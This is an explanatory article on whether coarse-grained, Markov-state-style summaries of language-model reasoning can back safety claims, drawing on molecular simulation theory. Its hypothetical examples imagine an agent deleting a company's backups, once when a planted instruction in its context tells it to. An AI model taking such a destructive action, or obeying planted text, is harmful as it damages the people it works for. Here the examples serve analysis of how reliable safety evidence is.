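# When can a coarse-grained explanation of a neural network support safety claims?

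## Background: simplified explanations, molecular simulation and safety claims

A coarse-grained explanation of a neural network summarizes the millions of numbers the network computes as a few named states or steps. Researchers often describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in this way. For example, they might say that a model moves between planning, checking and answering as it works on a problem. Someone responsible for the system might then argue that if the model nearly always checks before it answers, perhaps it will seldom act on a dangerous mistake. What would make the description good enough to support that conclusion?

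Chemists who simulate molecules have worked on a similar question for more than two decades. They replace the positions and velocities of thousands of atoms with a short list of shapes the molecule can take, and they have developed tests for whether that list still predicts what the molecule will do. Applying those tests to neural networks is still mostly a proposal, with only a few attempts so far.

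### Neural networks and what it means to explain them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the results to the next layer. The intermediate numbers computed for a given input are called activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

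A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write out pages of working, called a "chain of thought", before answering.

No programmer decides how the network should solve a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". As they describe it, researchers know every weight and can compute any activation exactly, repeat any run, and change any number mid-computation to see what happens. But in most cases, researchers still do not know why the network handles new inputs the way it does.

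A mechanistic explanation is meant to close that gap by identifying the causal steps inside the network that lead from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for such explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations. The difference matters for the planning-checking-answering summary because a description could predict a model's answers quite well from surface clues in the text even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the "checking" it describes.

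Any explanation that people can use leaves things out. A full list of the activations would omit nothing, but it would be as hard to understand as the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, using the example of a pendulum, where one equation and the starting conditions replace an endless table of positions. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A summary can therefore leave out detail, as long as that detail would not have changed the prediction someone wants to make.

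The detailed state of a system is a description of everything at one moment that affects its next step. A coarse state is a group of detailed states treated as one, and a coarse-graining is the rule that assigns each detailed state to its group. For a language model with fixed weights, the text so far is a sufficient detailed state, because the network computes the next token's probabilities from it. "Checking" would be a coarse state that covers an enormous number of different texts and activation patterns.

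Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, built a description of this kind from data. They split chains of thought into sentences, recorded the activations from a single layer at the last token of each sentence, reduced their dimensionality, and fitted a model in which the reasoning switches between a few hidden regimes. Averaged over datasets, the effective number of regimes was between 2.6 and 5.8, depending on the language model, and the regimes corresponded to recognisable stages of reasoning. The recordings left out the other layers and every token before the last in each sentence, so much of the detailed state was lost before any grouping began.

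### Molecular dynamics and the Markov state model

Molecular dynamics computes how the atoms in a molecule move. A program calculates the force on every atom from the atoms' current positions, uses Newton's second law to turn the forces into accelerations, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. According to the review *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*, the first such simulation, in 1957, modeled colliding hard spheres. The first simulation of a biological molecule came in 1977 and covered 9.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of the motion of a protein with 58 amino acids.

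Simulating a molecule's slow changes takes a very large number of steps. Bonds vibrate on a scale of about one femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond), whereas a molecule's overall shape changes over nanoseconds or milliseconds, as Schütte, Fischer and colleagues (1998) noted in *A Hybrid Monte Carlo Method for Essential Molecular Dynamics*. At one femtosecond per step, a millisecond takes a trillion steps. In *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems*, Noé and Nüske (2012) estimated that simulating a typical protein in water involves 10,000 to a million particles and 10 million to 10 billion steps, which they considered out of reach, or nearly so, even for special-purpose supercomputers. Biologists care most about the slow changes, which include folding and binding.

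A Markov state model attacks the problem by cutting many simulated trajectories into coarse states and recording how often the molecule passes from one to another. *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* lists five usual steps:

1. Choose features of the molecule to track.
2. Reduce them to a few variables.
3. Cluster the data into many small groups.
4. Merge these into a few long-lived states.
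5. Estimate the transition matrix.

The first four involve a good deal of judgement, but the fifth, in its simplest form, is arithmetic, which *Markov models of molecular kinetics* (Prinz, Wu and colleagues, 2011) sets out in full.

Each stored frame of a trajectory gets the label of its coarse state, so that a film of moving atoms becomes a sequence of labels. The modeller picks a lag time $\tau$, slides a window of that width along the sequence, and counts how often label $i$ at the start of the window goes with label $j$ at the end. Call that count $c_{ij}$. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the transition matrix:

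$$T_{ij}(\tau)=\frac{c_{ij}(\tau)}{\sum_k c_{ik}(\tau)}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ is the estimated probability of finding the molecule in state $j$ one lag time after it was in state $i$.

Take an invented protein with two coarse states, closed and open, and a lag time of 10 nanoseconds. Suppose the simulations yield 3,000 windows:

| | ends closed | ends open | row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **starts closed** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
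| **starts open** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Normalising the rows gives

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

A closed protein has a 5% chance of being open 10 nanoseconds later, and an open one has a 10% chance of being closed. The stationary distribution $\pi$ is the split between the two states that the matrix leaves unchanged, $\pi^{\top}T=\pi^{\top}$. With two states, this means the flows in the two directions are equal: $0.05\,\pi_{\text{closed}}=0.10\,\pi_{\text{open}}$. Since the two shares add up to one, the protein spends two thirds of its time closed and one third open.

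The matrix also gives predictions for times much longer than the lag. If every copy of the protein starts closed, 95% are closed after one lag time and 90.75% after two ($0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.10$). After ten lag times, or 100 nanoseconds, the share has fallen to about 73%, and it then settles towards 67%. Raising the matrix to the power $k$ gives the prediction for $k$ lag times.

Because each row is a set of conditional probabilities, the number of simulations started in each state does not matter. With ten times as many simulations from the open state, its row of counts might be 1,000 and 9,000, but the fractions would be the same. Many short simulations on separate computers can therefore replace one very long one. However, Prinz and colleagues require the starting points within each coarse state to follow the molecule's equilibrium distribution in that state.

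All of this assumes that the sequence of labels has the Markov property, meaning that the present state alone determines the probabilities of what comes next. The simulated atoms have this property by construction, but the labels generally don't. For example, a protein that has just closed may still be near the boundary and reopen easily, while one that settled into the closed shape long ago may not, yet both are labelled "closed". Earlier labels can therefore help predict the next one. This dependence on the past is called memory, and here it results from the coarse-graining. Besides the position within a state, chemists' models usually leave out velocities and often the surrounding water. Chemists try to measure how much these omissions make the model less accurate with standard checks such as implied timescales, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test and variational scores.

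Another problem is that with too little data, a rare transition can't be told apart from an impossible one. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable* (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, the chemist Vincent Voelz considers a protein that folds in about a microsecond and is moderately stable once folded, so its unfolding rate is only about 0.0002 of its folding rate. Simulations started from the folded state would have to run for a total of 5 milliseconds, on average, to show one unfolding event. With much less data than that, they will probably show none, just as they would if unfolding were impossible.

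### How the method developed

*Markov State Models* (Husic and Pande, 2018) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by the physicist Robert Zwanzig. He observed that if one chooses the states sensibly and the dynamics are complicated enough, the way the system reached its present state will not affect where it goes next, and transition rates become simple to estimate.

Schütte and colleagues supplied much of the mathematics in the late 1990s. Their 1998 paper defined a molecule's conformations as "almost invariant" sets, regions where a molecule that is inside now will very probably be inside again after a fixed time. It showed how to estimate the transition matrix from short simulations, using the small hydrocarbon n-pentane as an example. *A Direct Approach to Conformational Dynamics based on Hybrid Monte Carlo*, from the same group in January 1999, extended the method to a fragment of RNA three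 units long. The change in definition was important because a coarse state now depended on how the molecule behaved over time and no longer had to be a set of shapes that look alike to a chemist.

Five years later Swope, Pitera and Suits (2004), in *Describing Protein Folding Kinetics by Molecular Dynamics Simulations. 1. Theory*, examined what happens when states of a Markovian process are merged. The merged process appeared to have memory at fine time resolution, but it could become Markovian again over longer intervals if the states to merge were suitably chosen. Modellers therefore choose the lag time carefully. If the lag time is too short, memory makes the predictions inaccurate, and if it is too long, the model skips over the events of interest.

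Folding@home, a project launched in 2000, runs large numbers of short simulations on volunteers' computers. These simulations provide the kind of data needed to estimate a transition matrix. Husic and Pande report that by 2010 Voelz and colleagues had used them to model the folding of a 39-unit protein on a millisecond timescale.

Prinz and colleagues then derived an upper bound on the error that grouping introduces, and showed that finer states or a longer lag time reduce it. They also found that adding short-lived states near the boundaries between long-lived ones improved accuracy, although modellers had usually looked for the division into the most long-lived states. A summary of a language model that consists of three familiar verbs may likewise be less accurate than one with less tidy categories.

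The variational principle of Noé and Nüske, published in 2013 (preprint 2012), gave modellers a common way to compare choices of states. Husic and Pande, who subtitled their history "From an Art to a Science", regard it as the turning point from expert intuition to objective procedure. The specialists in the roundtable (current version dated 30 November 2026) are less sure. Its introduction says that building these models "can still be something of an art", and its conclusion records no consensus on what an ideal model looks like. Some contributors would drop the Markov assumption altogether. Researchers who apply these tests to neural networks are therefore borrowing from a mature field whose best practice is still unsettled.

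Few studies have applied these methods to neural networks, and those are recent. Harrasse and colleagues, writing in July 2026, ran a Chapman–Kolmogorov check on their regimes, and they cite a similar 2025 model of sentence-level activations. Researchers studying networks do not yet have anything comparable to the chemists' twenty years of trial and error. Part of the theory may also not apply to networks. Noé and Nüske, like Prinz and colleagues, assume a system in thermal equilibrium, where every transition happens as often forwards as backwards. A language model that starts from a question and stops at an answer has no such equilibrium.

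### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim states that a system will not, or will only rarely, do a specified harmful thing under stated conditions. For example, the system could be a language model that runs commands on a company's computers, and the harm could be deleting the company's backups. Safety claims differ greatly in the evidence they require.

- An average-frequency claim concerns the share of ordinary runs in which the harm occurs, for instance fewer than one in a thousand.
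- A rare-event claim puts a limit on a harm so infrequent that ordinary testing may never produce a case, for instance one run in ten million.
- A "never" claim rules the harm out in every run that the stated conditions allow.
- A claim about new conditions says how the system will behave in circumstances that the evidence does not cover, such as after further training, with an unfamiliar tool, or with a user who is trying to cause the deletion.

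## When a coarse description can predict its own future

All of these claims concern what a system will do later. If the evidence for one of them is a coarse description, such as a model's movement between planning, checking and answering, that description has to predict later coarse states from the present one, without the detail that the grouping discarded. This condition is called closure. Mathematicians know exactly when it holds for a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on its present state), but few real systems meet the exact condition.

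### Exact closure

The standard theorem comes from a textbook by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, and Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) restate it in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*. Take a Markov chain in which $P(x,y)$ is the probability of moving from detailed state $x$ to detailed state $y$, and sort the detailed states into groups. The grouped process is a Markov chain for every possible starting point if, and only if, all the members of a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group:

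$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\quad\text{for all }x,x'\text{ in }A,$$

for every pair of groups $A$ and $B$. A chain that meets this condition is strongly lumpable, and the shared values are the entries of the coarse transition matrix.

Kemeny and Snell's own example is the weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
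| **Rain** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Snow** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" loses no information about whether tomorrow will be nice or bad, because sun follows each with probability 1/4. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" does lose information about whether it will snow tomorrow, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4. Closure therefore depends on both the system and the grouping.

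Atay and colleagues also give a more general form of the condition, which doesn't depend on probabilities. Write $\phi$ for the rule that moves the detailed state forward by one step, $\pi$ for the coarse-graining and $\psi$ for a proposed coarse rule. One can move forward and then group, which gives $\pi(\phi(x))$, or group and then move forward, which gives $\psi(\pi(x))$. The coarse description is closed if the two routes always agree. If they disagree, the largest gap over the detailed states of interest, $\mathcal A$, measures the failure:

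$$\delta=\sup_{x\in\mathcal A}\lVert\pi(\phi(x))-\psi(\pi(x))\rVert$$

Another way to handle a failure of exact closure is to replace the differing transition rates of a group's members with their mean. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (Timár, Ward and Simon, 2026) does this for processes such as epidemics. The less the rates vary within a group, the closer the result is to exact closure.

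A safety claim can hold on average but fail in the worst case. Suppose that one "checking" text in a million leads straight to deleting the backups, while the others almost never do. That text barely changes the average over the group, so a claim about ordinary runs may still hold. But the worst-case gap $\delta$ is large, and a claim that "checking" texts never lead to deletion would be false.

Exact closure is easiest to find in highly symmetric systems. Atay and colleagues consider 100 people in two communities of 50, each holding one of two opinions and usually copying someone else's. If everyone copies everyone else equally often, the total number who hold an opinion is enough for closure. If people copy members of their own community more often, the total's future also depends on its past values, and closure requires a separate count for each community. They expect Markov behaviour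 at a coarse level only in exceptional cases, and say that irregular rules make it less likely. A trained network has a vast number of unequal weights, so exact closure under a short list of readable labels would be surprising, and it is more useful to ask how far a description falls short of it.

### Closure for some starting points only

Strong lumpability requires the grouped process to be a Markov chain with a fixed rule for every starting distribution, while weak lumpability requires this for at least one. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an observer who sees only the top card of a pack.

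In one kind of shuffle, the dealer moves a randomly chosen card to the top. Every card is equally likely to be the next top card, whatever the order of the pack, so the chain is strongly lumpable when orders are grouped by top card. In another, the dealer moves the top card to a random position. If the pack started in random order, every card is again equally likely to come next, and remembering earlier top cards doesn't help predict it. But if a four-card pack starts in the known order Queen, Jack, Ace, King, the Jack will be the next top card with probability 3/4. With the same shuffle and grouping, remembering earlier top cards now helps predict later ones, because it gives some information about where the other cards are.

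*Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) gives a related theorem for regular chains, in which some fixed number of steps can lead from any state to any other. According to the theorem, if a coarse description is closed for one starting distribution, it is also closed for the steady state. If the theorem is right, data from a settled system are the best data in which to look for closure.

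This is not much of a problem for chemists, who usually want to describe a molecule at equilibrium. For a language model, the starting distribution is the mix of prompts. A description that has no memory on a company's ordinary prompts may have a lot of memory on prompts from a user who is trying to get the backups deleted.

The pack in random order also separates closure from the mere absence of memory. The sequence of top cards has no memory, yet anyone who could peek at the second card would predict the next top card far better, with a probability of 51/52 for a full pack instead of 1/52. Atay and colleagues call a coarse description informationally closed if seeing the detailed state would not improve its predictions. They prove that informational closure implies the Markov property but that the reverse does not hold. With $Y_t$ for the coarse state, $X_t$ for the detailed state and $I(\cdot\,;\cdot\mid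 Y_t)$ for the information that one quantity adds about another once $Y_t$ is known, their result is

$$I(Y_{t+1};X_t\mid Y_t)\;\ge\;I(Y_{t+1};Y_{t-1},Y_{t-2},\ldots\mid Y_t)$$

The left side measures how much the discarded detail would improve the prediction, and the right side measures how much the coarse past would improve it. A test for memory estimates only the right side, so it gives a lower bound on what the grouping has lost. A harmful step could depend on a detail that is not reflected in the earlier labels, and the test would miss that dependence.

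### How grouping creates memory

*Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) uses a small example to show where memory comes from. A particle sits on one of eight sites in a row. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, with probability 1/3 each. At the two end sites, where one move is impossible, it stays with probability 2/3. The eight sites are the detailed states, and in the long run the particle spends an eighth of its time on each.

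Now group the sites in neighbouring pairs: {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8}. Averaging over the two members of each pair, with equal weights because the particle visits them equally often, gives the coarse transition matrix:

| From | To {1,2} | To {3,4} | To {5,6} | To {7,8} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1,2}** | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| **{3,4}** | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **{5,6}** | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
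| **{7,8}** | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The members of a pair differ in where they can go next, as the stepping rule shows for the left half of the row (the right half is its mirror image):

| Site | Moves to the pair on the left | Stays in its pair | Moves to the pair on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | none exists | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | none exists | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

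Sites 3 and 4 have the same chance of leaving their pair, but they leave in opposite directions. The matrix entry of 1/6 is the average of 1/3 for one site and 0 for the other. Strong lumpability fails in every pair.

Suppose the label has just changed from {1,2} to {3,4}. The particle must have entered at site 3, so its chance of going straight back is 1/3 and its chance of going on to {5,6} is zero. If it had come from {5,6}, it would be at site 4, with a 1/3 chance of going back to {5,6} and no chance of going on to {1,2}. The matrix gives 1/6 for each direction in both cases. The particle has no memory, but the previous label gives information that the present label lacks about which of the two sites it is on.

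How long this memory lasts depends on the pair. If the particle stays in {3,4} for one step after entering, it is equally likely to be on either site, and the matrix is right until the particle leaves. The memory lasts longer in the end pair, {1,2}. A particle that has just entered {1,2} leaves at the next step with probability 1/3. After one step inside, the probability is 1/6, and after two it is 2/15, because a particle that has not yet left is increasingly likely to be on site 1, from which it cannot leave the pair directly.

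The averages also depend on how the particle is being used. Aristoff and colleagues change the experiment so that a particle that reaches {7,8} restarts at site 2 on the following step. The stepping rule at sites 3 to 6 is the same as before, but the particle now spends more time on site 3 than on site 4, in the ratio 12 to 9, and more on site 5 than on site 6, in the ratio 6 to 3. The correct matrix for this experiment is

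| From | To {1,2} | To {3,4} | To {5,6} | To {7,8} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1,2}** | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| **{3,4}** | 4/21 | 14/21 | 3/21 | 0 |
| **{5,6}** | 0 | 2/9 | 6/9 | 1/9 |
| **{7,8}** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From {3,4} the particle now goes left with probability 4/21 and right with probability 3/21, compared with 1/6 for each in the first matrix. Reusing the middle rows of the first matrix here would give biased answers, even if they had been measured with unlimited data. In a strongly lumpable chain the middle rows would have stayed the same, because the probability of moving to each group would not depend on which member of its current group the particle was on.

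### Compression, one-step accuracy and readability

The pairing is easy to mistake for a closed description because it halves the number of states and its one-step predictions are exactly right on average for a particle at equilibrium. It goes wrong only when someone uses the matrix for a second step or on particles with a known history. Low error in predicting the next label therefore isn't enough to justify a prediction about a long run.

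Compression and closure are independent. Putting all eight sites in one group gives a closed description with the most compression possible, but it predicts only that the particle is on one of the eight sites. Keeping all eight sites separate is also closed, with no compression. Common methods for reducing the dimension of a network's activations keep the directions in which the activations vary most, but the network's next step may depend on a discarded direction in which they hardly vary.

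Readable labels aren't necessarily closed either. In the Land of Oz, "no snow" is as easy to understand as "bad weather", but only "bad weather" is closed. Gregory Bowman, a contributor to the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, treats readability and quantitative prediction as competing goals. His group uses models with thousands to tens of thousands of small states for comparison with experiments, and merges those states into a few tens for pictures and interpretation. Researchers who want a handful of named stages for a language model want one description to be both readable and quantitatively predictive.

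### Lag times and the memory kernel

The usual remedy for memory is a longer lag time, and Aristoff and colleagues use two times for each group to say how long it should be. The relaxation time is how long a trajectory takes to forget where it entered the group, and the exit time is how long it then takes to leave. The lag time $\tau$ should lie well between them:

$$t_{\text{relax}}\ll\tau\ll t_{\text{exit}}$$

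The lag must be long enough that a particle's point of entry into a group no longer affects its next transition, but short enough that the model doesn't miss whole visits to other groups. No lag meets both requirements in the eight-site chain. In a middle pair, the effect of the entry point takes one step to fade, and the particle leaves after three steps on average. A lag of several hundred steps would remove the dependence on the past, but every transition probability would then be close to 1/4, and the model would predict only each group's long-run share.

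The same difficulty can arise with real molecules. Aristoff and colleagues cite a catalogue of 138 local energy minima for a chain of only three amino acids. Any computationally feasible grouping of a whole protein puts many such minima in one coarse state, and a single lag time may not suit all the states. They regard a protein model with 100 to 1,000 strictly Markovian states as practically unattainable.

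The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which takes its name from the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, describes the memory exactly. Let $q(t)$ be the list of probabilities of the coarse states at time $t$. For a finite Markov chain in continuous time, Churilov (2026), in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics*, derives

$$\frac{dq(t)}{dt}=K\,q(t)+\int_0^t M(s)\,q(t-s)\,ds$$

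The matrix $K$ contains the rates that a memoryless model would use. The memory kernel $M(s)$ measures how strongly the coarse state from a time $s$ ago still affects how the coarse state changes now. Its three factors describe how the coarse state affects the discarded detail, how that detail evolves by itself for a time $s$, and how it then affects the coarse state. This form of the equation assumes that every run starts from a standard mix of detailed states within each group, and a different mix adds another term. For a process that moves in separate steps, a sum replaces the integral.

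In the roundtable, Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang say that a Markov state model is valid only if its lag time is sufficiently longer than the time the kernel takes to decay. The alternatives they give are to choose states that shorten the kernel or to keep the kernel in the model. Churilov proves that the kernel also determines the smallest number of extra variables that would make the coarse description exact again. These variables need not behave like probabilities, let alone have a readable meaning. To find them from observations alone, an experimenter has to start many runs from the same mix of detailed states. That is hard in a laboratory, but a researcher can rerun a language model on the same set of texts as often as needed.

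### State and time in a neural network

The theorems apply to any process with states and steps, and a network's states and steps can be defined in several ways. Most current language models are transformers, which compute a list of activations, called an activation vector, for each token of the text at each layer. An operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into those of later tokens.

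| One step of time | Full detailed state | Random or deterministic | Does the rule change between steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer** | The activation vectors of all tokens so far, at that layer | Deterministic | Yes, each layer normally has its own weights |
| **Token** | The whole context, meaning all the text the network can use | Random if the program draws tokens by probability, deterministic if it always takes the likeliest | No, while weights and settings stay fixed |
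| **Reasoning sentence** | The whole context at the end of the sentence | As for tokens | No, but a step covers a varying number of tokens |
| **Conversation turn** | The context, plus whatever determines the replies of users and tools | Random in practice | Often, as users change their aims and tools change |
| **Training step** | The weights, the training algorithm's stored averages, and its place in the data and schedule | Random through the order of the data, deterministic once that is fixed | Usually, as the size of the updates follows a schedule |

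The network's detailed state, in the sense of the theorems, is the whole context, not just the activation vector of the latest token. At the last layer, this vector determines the probabilities of the next token. But to process that next token, the network also uses stored results from all the earlier ones, so two texts with the same final vector can give different probabilities for the token after that.

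The context also weakens the argument for a longer lag. Random collisions scramble the details of how a molecule entered a shape, but a transformer can still access earlier text unchanged until it drops out of the context. If the first line of a document instructs the model to delete the backups after its tenth check, the first nine checks can be identical to ordinary ones. The effect of earlier text does not have to fade with time, so no lag is reliably long enough.

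**Reasoning sentences.** The regimes that Harrasse and colleagues fitted to chains of thought are coarse states at the scale of sentences. Their recordings left out most of the context, so we should expect some memory even if the recorded vectors were grouped perfectly. A sentence can also be five tokens long or fifty, so a lag of one sentence is not a fixed amount of computation, as 10 nanoseconds is of molecular motion.

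Across conversation turns, the network is only part of the system. The detailed state also includes the user's intentions and, if the network runs commands on a company's computers, the files on those computers. A coarse description of the network's activations could predict its own future for a fixed context and still fail to predict the next turn, because the user's message comes from outside the network.

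**Training steps.** Activations cannot serve as the detailed state during training, because the weights that produce them are changing. A label such as "checking", defined by a region of activation space, may cover different behaviour after an update. Closure between tokens in the current model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of closure after further training.

**Layers.** A given text always produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so randomness at this scale comes only from the choice of input. Atay and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can look random after grouping, because the discarded detail decides what happens next. Strong lumpability is therefore a strict condition. Each detailed state moves to a single group with probability 1, so closure requires all members of a group to move to the same next group. A description in which "planning"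 at one layer is followed by "checking" at the next with probability 0.7 is not strongly lumpable. The 0.7 depends on the mix of inputs and could change with a different mix.

### Molecular assumptions that fail

Prinz and colleagues assume that the full molecular state has the Markov property, which also holds for a network if its detailed state is complete. They also assume that the molecule eventually visits every part of its state space, settles into one stationary distribution, and obeys detailed balance, meaning that flows between any two states are equal in both directions. They justify detailed balance by a physical constraint that has no equivalent for computation on powered hardware. If a molecule at equilibrium tended to go round a loop of states in one direction, a machine could use that tendency to turn heat alone into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

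Without equilibrium, there is no natural set of weights for averaging over the members of a group. The transition matrix then depends on which prompts the researcher used and which part of each run they recorded, just as the two matrices of the eight-site chain depend on how the particle restarts. Implied timescales, which describe the return to equilibrium in a molecule, also change meaning. If every run of a language model ends in the state "answered", the stationary distribution puts all the probability there, and the slowest timescale may mostly reflect how long the runs last. A Chapman–Kolmogorov test still makes sense, because a Markov chain with a fixed rule should pass from any starting point. But a failure could come from memory or from a poor match between the data for one step and the data for several steps.

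Detailed balance guarantees that the eigenvalues of the transition matrix are real numbers, which allows chemists to read them as simple decay times. Without it, some eigenvalues may be complex, and these describe movement around a cycle as well as decay. The variational principle of Noé and Nüske also relies on detailed balance, although the roundtable cites a generalisation that does not.

Software for modeling molecules sometimes imposes detailed balance on the data, such as by averaging the numbers of transitions counted in each direction between two states. If a language model went from planning to checking 100 times and never went back, averaging would give 50 transitions each way and erase the order of the stages. Giuseppe Giangreco and Amedeo Caflisch warn in the roundtable that even for molecules, imposing detailed balance on too little data can cause large errors, usually by creating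 shortcuts that make the predicted changes too fast.

The reverse mistake is to infer that the detailed states are in balance because the groups are. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example of a four-state chain in which probability circulates in one direction. When the states are combined into two groups, the flows between the groups are equal in both directions, so an observer who sees only the groups would wrongly conclude that the system obeys detailed balance.

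The third assumption, a fixed rule, is easy to overlook because it is so basic to molecular simulation. Crane and colleagues give an example in group theory that amounts to moving a marker around a ring of places. At each step, a fair coin decides whether the marker stays put or moves one place, clockwise on odd steps and anticlockwise on even steps. If the starting direction is known, the probabilities for the marker's next position depend on its current position and not on earlier ones, but the rule alternates between steps.

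Suppose a researcher pools all the steps into one matrix, in which the marker stays with probability 1/2 and moves each way with probability 1/4. On a ring of ten places, applying this matrix twice gives a probability of 1/8 that the marker is two places from its start. The true probability is zero, because the marker cannot move the same way twice in a row. Although the error looks like memory, removing it requires a separate matrix for each kind of step, not a finer grouping of the places. Chains of thought may need something similar if the early sentences of a solution follow one another differently from the late ones.

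### Closure when each layer has its own rule

For layers, the changing rule is built in, so the closure condition has to allow for it. Let $F_\ell$ be the computation that takes the activations $x$ at layer $\ell$ to those at layer $\ell+1$. Let $\pi_\ell$ be the coarse-graining at layer $\ell$, which may differ between layers because the same activation vector can play different roles in them. The description is closed if for each layer there is a coarse rule $g_\ell$ such that

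$$\pi_{\ell+1}(F_\ell(x))=g_\ell(\pi_\ell(x))$$

for every $x$ that the permitted inputs can produce. In words, any two inputs with the same label at one layer must have the same label at the next. This is the condition of Atay and colleagues with a separate rule for each step. Causal abstraction, a framework for testing explanations by changing activations, uses a related condition.

There is also a version for steps that involve chance. Write $P_\ell$ for the detailed transition matrix at step $\ell$, and $C_\ell$ for a table of zeros and ones that assigns each detailed state to its group. Closure then requires a coarse matrix $p_\ell$ with

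$$P_\ell\,C_{\ell+1}=C_\ell\,p_\ell$$

If the same rule applies at every step, this reduces to Kemeny and Snell's theorem, and Timár and colleagues use the continuous-time form of the same equation. The prediction across $k$ layers is the product $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, whereas a chemist would raise a single matrix to the power $k$. The network therefore has no single matrix whose eigenvalues could give implied timescales for the whole network. One long simulation of a molecule can supply thousands of transitions for the same matrix, but one pass through a network supplies only one transition of its full state between any two neighbouring layers. Estimating the matrices therefore requires many different inputs, and the result holds for that collection of inputs.

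Small errors at each layer can add up. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the share of inputs for which the coarse rule at layer $\ell$ gives the wrong next label. If we start from the first label and apply the rules in sequence, the final label is wrong for at most a share $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\cdots$ of the inputs. With 50 steps and a 1% error at each, this guarantees only that the final label is right for at least half of the inputs. The true error may be much lower because mistakes can overlap or cancel, but to measure it we have to compare the prediction over many layers with what the network does.

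## Two tests for memory: implied timescales and the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation

Chemists routinely make this kind of comparison. If a coarse description has no memory and its rule does not change, the transition matrix for a short lag time determines the matrix for every longer one. A modeller can therefore estimate both matrices from the same data and check whether the short-lag matrix predicts the long-lag one. The implied-timescale test compares each relaxation process's decay time across lag times, while the Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares predicted and estimated transition probabilities. Both tests need only a sequence of labels, so researchers can also run them on labelled chains of thought.

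### Implied timescales

The invented protein with a closed and an open state shows where an implied timescale comes from. In the long run, 67% of the copies are closed. If every copy starts closed, the closed share is 33 percentage points above that level at first, 28 points above it after one lag time of 10 nanoseconds, and 24 points above it after two. Each lag time multiplies the excess by 0.85. This factor is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix because the matrix shrinks the excess of closed copies and the matching shortage of open ones by the same factor.

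An exponential decay with time constant $t$ multiplies the excess by $e^{-\tau/t}$ over a lag time $\tau$. Setting this equal to the eigenvalue $\lambda(\tau)$ and solving for $t$ gives the implied timescale:

$$\lambda(\tau)=e^{-\tau/t}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=-\frac{\tau}{\ln\lambda(\tau)}$$

For the protein, $t=-10/\ln 0.85$, or about 62 nanoseconds. After that time, 37% of the original excess is left. A matrix for $n$ states has $n$ eigenvalues. One is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution, which doesn't decay. Each of the others gives a timescale, and the largest one below 1 gives the slowest.

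Now suppose the labels have the Markov property. Moving forward by $n$ lag times is then the same as applying the matrix $n$ times, which raises each eigenvalue to the power $n$ and leaves the patterns alone. The timescale at the longer lag is

$$t(n\tau)=-\frac{n\tau}{\ln\lambda(\tau)^n}=-\frac{n\tau}{n\ln\lambda(\tau)}=t(\tau)$$

A memoryless model with a fixed rule therefore has the same implied timescales at every lag. If an estimated timescale changes with the lag by more than sampling noise can explain, the process has memory, its rule changes, or both.

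The eight-site chain, with its sites grouped in neighbouring pairs, fails this test. Its slowest process is the evening out of an imbalance between the left and right halves of the row, and the exact eight-state matrix gives that process a timescale of 19.2 steps. The paired model gives the following values, calculated for unlimited data:

| Lag (steps) | Implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|
| **1** | 9.7 |
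| **2** | 14.3 |
| **5** | 16.7 |
| **20** | 18.5 |
| **50** | 18.9 |
| **True value** | 19.2 |

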